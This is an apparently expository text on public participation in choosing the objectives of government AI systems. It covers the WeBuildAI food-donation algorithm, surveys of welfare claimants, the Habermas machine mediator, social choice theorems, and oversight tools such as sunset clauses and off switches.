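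### Models that vote on food donations

The Pittsburgh charity 412 Food Rescue sends volunteers to carry surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations such as shelters and food pantries. Its staff chose who received each donation, and on a busy day one person might handle more than 100. A fifth of the organisations received 70% of the donations, partly because staff tended to remember those they had helped recently. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year helping the people involved design an algorithm to recommend recipients.

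Staff, volunteers, donors and employees of the recipient organisations each built a model of their own priorities. Each participant chose which recipient should get the food in 40 to 50 imaginary pairs. The pairs differed in up to eight factors, including travel time, local poverty and the number of weeks since the last donation. A program then estimated how much weight the participant gave to each factor. Participants could also write their own scoring rule. Of the 15 who compared the two versions, ten preferred the one learned from their choices and five the rule they had written.

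When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the possible recipients, and a *Borda count* combines the rankings. With three options, a first place earns two points, a second place one and a third place none. Participants thought some groups should count for more, and on average gave staff 46 votes out of 100, recipient organisations 24, volunteers 19 and donors 11. Suppose everyone within a group agrees, and three shelters could take the food:

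| Group | Votes | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | North | South | East |
| Volunteers | 19 | North | South | East |
| Recipient organisations | 24 | South | East | North |
| Donors | 11 | South | East | North |

South wins the Borda count with 135 points to North's 130, although groups with 65 of the 100 votes prefer North. South scores higher because nobody ranks it last.

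The researchers tested the algorithm on 1,760 past donations. Inequality between organisations fell from 68 under the staff's decisions to 42 under the algorithm's, on a scale where 0 means that all receive the same number of donations and 100 means that one receives everything. The food would have gone to somewhat poorer areas, and the median trip would have shortened from 6.15 miles to 5.5. The algorithm shows its top 12 choices to a member of staff, who makes the decision. One employee said a computer would never know, for example, that people at one place love peaches and bake pies with them.

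The exercise also corrected the staff's assumption that volunteers cared mainly about short drives, when in fact the volunteers' models varied widely. Staff discovered that they disagreed among themselves, too, about whether to favour large organisations.

The way the researchers asked people for their priorities could change the answer. One employee wrote a rule that favoured poor areas, but when she chose between pairs of options, she favoured short trips. She kept the model based on her choices because she thought it was more practical. Neither version is obviously her real view, so a government that asks the public for an objective also has to choose how to ask.

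No models represented the people who ate the food. Employees of the recipient organisations spoke for them, because the charity had no contact details for them and the researchers thought these people knew too little about how deliveries worked. The participants were nearly all white and had volunteered for the study. *Scaling Participation in Modular AI Systems* (2026) suggests that a similar vote could govern AI systems assembled from many people's contributions, but it does not implement one.

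### When the average leaves out the people affected

Speaking for other people is harder than it seems, even with good intentions. *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants* (Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2025) reports a survey of 3,249 people in the US and UK about AI systems that decide welfare claims faster but wrongly reject more of them.

The first study had 987 American participants, a fifth of them claimants. Each rated 36 combinations of speed and error, in which the AI system was one to six weeks faster than officials and made 5% to 30% more wrongful rejections. The scale ran from 0 (definitely prefer an official) to 100 (definitely prefer the AI system). On average, participants would accept 2.4 percentage points more wrongful rejections for each week saved. The second study asked 1,462 people in Britain about Universal Credit, the country's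 main working-age benefit, and they would accept about 5 points more for each week saved.

Within these averages, claimants' ratings were 5.9 points lower than other people's in the US and 5.7 points lower in Britain. The gap is modest on a scale of 100, but it could decide a close vote. Suppose a government adopts an AI system whenever the average rating is above 50. If non-claimants average 52 and claimants 46.1, and claimants make up a fifth of the public, the overall average is 50.8 and the government adopts the system. If the two groups counted equally, the average would be just over 49 and the government would keep its officials.

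Some participants had to answer as they thought the other group would. British participants earned £0.03 for each answer within 5 points of that group's true average. Non-claimants still overestimated claimants' willingness to use AI by 4.2 points, while claimants' guesses about non-claimants were off by a statistically insignificant 0.9 points. Non-claimants did no better if they knew claimants or had once claimed another benefit. Telling participants that a claimant could appeal to an official did not clearly change their preferences.

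In a third study, 800 Americans chose between pairs of AI systems that differed in speed and accuracy. Claimants gave speed only about half as much weight as non-claimants did, but they also gave accuracy slightly less weight, which complicates the obvious explanation that claimants care more about mistakes. Dong and colleagues think claimants may care about something else that non-claimants fail to recognise. If so, even a survey of claimants would miss it if the questions covered only speed and accuracy.

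An average of public opinion can therefore leave out the views of the people a policy affects most, and asking everyone else to consider them doesn't reliably correct this. Taxpayers also have a legitimate interest in how a welfare system works, so claimants shouldn't necessarily decide alone. But a government could publish each group's answers separately, and ask claimants what the questions left out before it chooses an objective.

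### AI as a mediator

Surveys and votes record what people already think, but discussion may change their minds. The *Habermas machine*, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, uses language models to mediate between people who disagree. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) reports tests of it with more than 5,000 people in Britain, usually in groups of five.

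Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. A voting rule combines these predictions to select drafts to show the group. Members rank the drafts and criticise the winner, again in private. The system then writes revised statements, and members rank those too.

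Participants preferred the system's statement to a human mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, but they could earn a bonus for winning. The revised statements were more popular than the first ones, and agreement within groups rose by about eight percentage points on average. In one set of groups, the share that reached unanimity rose from 22.8% to 38.6%. When people only read each other's opinions, agreement did not rise.

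The system also represented minorities fairly well. Minorities averaged 29% of a group, and the first statements gave their opinions a weight of 0.29. After people criticised the drafts, the weight rose to 0.36. The researchers repeated the exercise with 200 people who matched the British population and got similar results.

The system can't check facts, so a group with mistaken beliefs may agree on a mistaken statement. The 200 people also heard no expert testimony, unlike members of a normal *citizens' assembly*, in which randomly chosen residents study an issue and make recommendations. The statements may also be too vague to serve as an objective. People may agree that a loan scheme should "protect jobs while using public money responsibly" without agreeing on how much to spend to protect each job. Such a statement may succeed because it leaves this trade-off open, much like Sunstein's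 incompletely theorized agreements.

Participants also have to read, write and come back for each round. *Habermolt* (2026) identifies their limited attention as the main obstacle to larger discussions, and proposes that AI representatives deliberate for them. This would save time, but a representative can draw only on what the person it represents has said or implied. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026) argues that assemblies are valuable partly because citizens practise the skills democracy needs. People would get less of that practice if software deliberated for them.

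### Use by public bodies

Governments have so far used AI mainly to organise what residents write. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) describes how California used AI in a public discussion about rebuilding after the 2025 Los Angeles fires. Fort Collins, Colorado, used it to analyse more than 4,000 long responses about a disputed piece of land. Edinger reported that Washington, D.C., has launched a pilot of a discussion tool called deliberation.io. The MJ, a British local government magazine, described a planned trial of another system for adult social care in Camden and a local plan in South Staffordshire.

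These projects show that public bodies want such tools, but not yet that the tools improve policy. A summary can also hide an objection, as with comments on federal rules. In Weinberg's example, 200 of 10,000 people who comment on a transit plan worry about one immigrant neighbourhood, and the summary puts their comments under "community impact". Weinberg would let participants see how the system categorised their comments and flag errors. He also warns that most public bodies lack the staff to check such a system and depend on the companies that sell it.

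Snohomish County, in the US state of Washington, asked residents how its government should use AI. According to the democracy group Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government*, 29 randomly selected residents met over three weekends in spring 2026. (The think tank New America, in *Assembling in the Age of AI*, puts the number at 40.) The residents wanted people to remain responsible for decisions about rights and benefits. They also wanted the county to disclose its use of AI, test new systems in pilots and check them regularly. The county council had not agreed to adopt the proposals, but it had agreed in advance to respond to them, which made them harder to ignore.

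### What voting rules cannot guarantee

Combining people's views requires a rule. *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (Mishra, 2023) applies the theorems of Arrow and Sen to language models trained on human ratings.

Mishra concludes from Arrow's theorem that there is no single correct way to combine the raters' preferences. One of the theorem's conditions fails in the food donation example. South beats North 135 points to 130, but if the East shelter closes for the day, North beats South 65 to 35, even though nobody has changed their mind about either.

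Different rules can also pick different winners from the same votes. With the percentages from one of Mishra's examples, suppose a welfare agency asks the public to rank three possible priorities:

| Share of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Speed | Accuracy | Low cost |
| 45% | Accuracy | Low cost | Speed |
| 25% | Low cost | Speed | Accuracy |

Accuracy wins if the agency counts only first choices. But if the agency eliminates the least popular option, low cost, and holds a runoff, speed beats accuracy 55% to 45%. An agency that picked the voting rule after seeing the votes could therefore choose which of the two wins. For this reason, Mishra wants developers to publish their voting rules, and it seems at least as important for governments to do so.

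Mishra concludes from Sen's theorem that no democratic method can align one AI system with everyone's private preferences. He recommends building separate systems for particular groups and tasks. This suits a classroom chatbot, but a welfare agency has to apply the same law to every claimant.

The theorems are less damaging to public control than they may appear. Elections face the same difficulties, and countries use them anyway because the alternatives are worse. As in the earlier replies to Arrow and Sen, people can grade the options instead of ranking them, and private choices can stay outside the vote.

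Some choices are also simple enough to avoid the problems in the theorems. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority voting works consistently when options lie on a line and each voter prefers those closer to a favourite point. Suppose five councillors think a saved job is worth £2,000, £5,000, £6,000, £9,000 and £20,000. The middle figure, £6,000, beats any other figure in a two-way vote. The councillor who favours £20,000 gains nothing by claiming to want £100,000, because the middle figure stays the same. At £6,000 per job, the software firm in the earlier loan example gets the money. The method becomes unreliable when councillors must settle several linked numbers at once, such as the value of a job, of a repaid pound and of a business in a poor town.

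### Elections, hearings, courts and the off switch

A vote on an objective gives people more precise control than an election, but it can't replace the other ways democracies control their governments.

| Method | What it can change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Vote on the objective | The priorities of one system | Voters can choose only among the options they are given |
| Election | The government | One vote covers hundreds of policies |
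| Public hearing | What officials know about likely harm | Officials can ignore what they hear |
| Court case | An unlawful decision or rule | Someone usually has to suffer harm first |
| Sunset clause | Whether the system continues | Legislators may renew it without looking closely |
| Off switch | Whether the system runs today | Someone must do the work another way |

Courts matter most when the majority is wrong. A town could vote for a fraud detector that targets one nationality, but the vote would not make it lawful. Elections are also needed because they let voters hold ministers responsible for policy. A public vote on the objective could weaken that accountability, since ministers could answer every complaint by saying that the people had chosen the objective, even though the ministers had written the options and bought the software.

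A *sunset clause* ends a law or programme on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Suppose a 15-member council needs eight votes to pass anything. Six members want to keep an AI system, six want to end it and three won't commit. Since neither side has eight votes, the system continues if there is no sunset clause and ends if there is one. The clause makes the supporters produce evidence, which they are usually better placed to do because the agency holds the records.

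Ending some systems could do more harm than keeping them. Surgeons still need a way to allocate livers the day after a scoring formula expires, and claimants still need their benefits. The law should therefore name a substitute, such as the previous rule or decisions by trained staff. The power to switch a system off also depends on having that substitute. Amsterdam could easily abandon Smart Check because it still had its caseworkers, but a city that had dismissed them five years earlier would have had much less choice.

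### Values people notice only after harm

The Snohomish residents asked for human responsibility, openness and regular checks. People can name such values before a system exists because they apply to almost any public decision. Values that depend on a technical detail are much harder to anticipate. If asked what makes organ allocation fair, few people would think to say that a formula should count survival beyond five years.

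Some values also go unnoticed because people have never had to defend them. Boston families had little reason to mention an 8:30 start for younger children until the new timetable threatened it. Some harms are hard to recognise from a single case. An Australian who received a false Robodebt letter might have blamed a clerical error, and only comparing many letters would have exposed the faulty method.

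The people at risk sometimes see a problem early, as the patient group that warned about the liver formula did. It is therefore worth giving affected people a say in advance, provided that officials have to answer them. Katzman, Green and Dillahunt (2026) observe in *Designing for Proactive Accountability* that the governance of new technology is often reactive, which leaves marginalised communities with little power until after the harm has occurred.

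Scheduled revisions give people a chance to raise values that nobody anticipated. Without them, the people harmed must first draw enough attention to force a review, and they are often ill, poor or few in number. Scheduled revision is also consistent with the theorem supporting repeated updates to an incomplete objective, although that result relies on demanding assumptions.

The right interval between reviews depends on how quickly harm builds up and how soon it can be detected. A border testing system that gets laboratory results within two days can change its priorities every week. Reviewers of a liver allocation formula can't wait for five years of survival data, so they should run the formula on past patients before launch and compare the results by age and illness. They should also be able to call an early review if complaints from one group suddenly rise.

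If the objective changes often, staff have to keep learning new rules, and families can't plan around a school timetable that changes every year. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that repeated consultation without tangible results may make people tired of taking part. A council could briefly check the results for each affected group every year, and reconsider the objective only every few years or after a serious failure.

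Officials also need the practical means to make changes, or agreed revisions can be delayed for years, as they were in the liver scheme. A government that buys an AI system should put the cost and deadline of future revisions in the original contract, and rehearse a revision before the system makes its first real decision.
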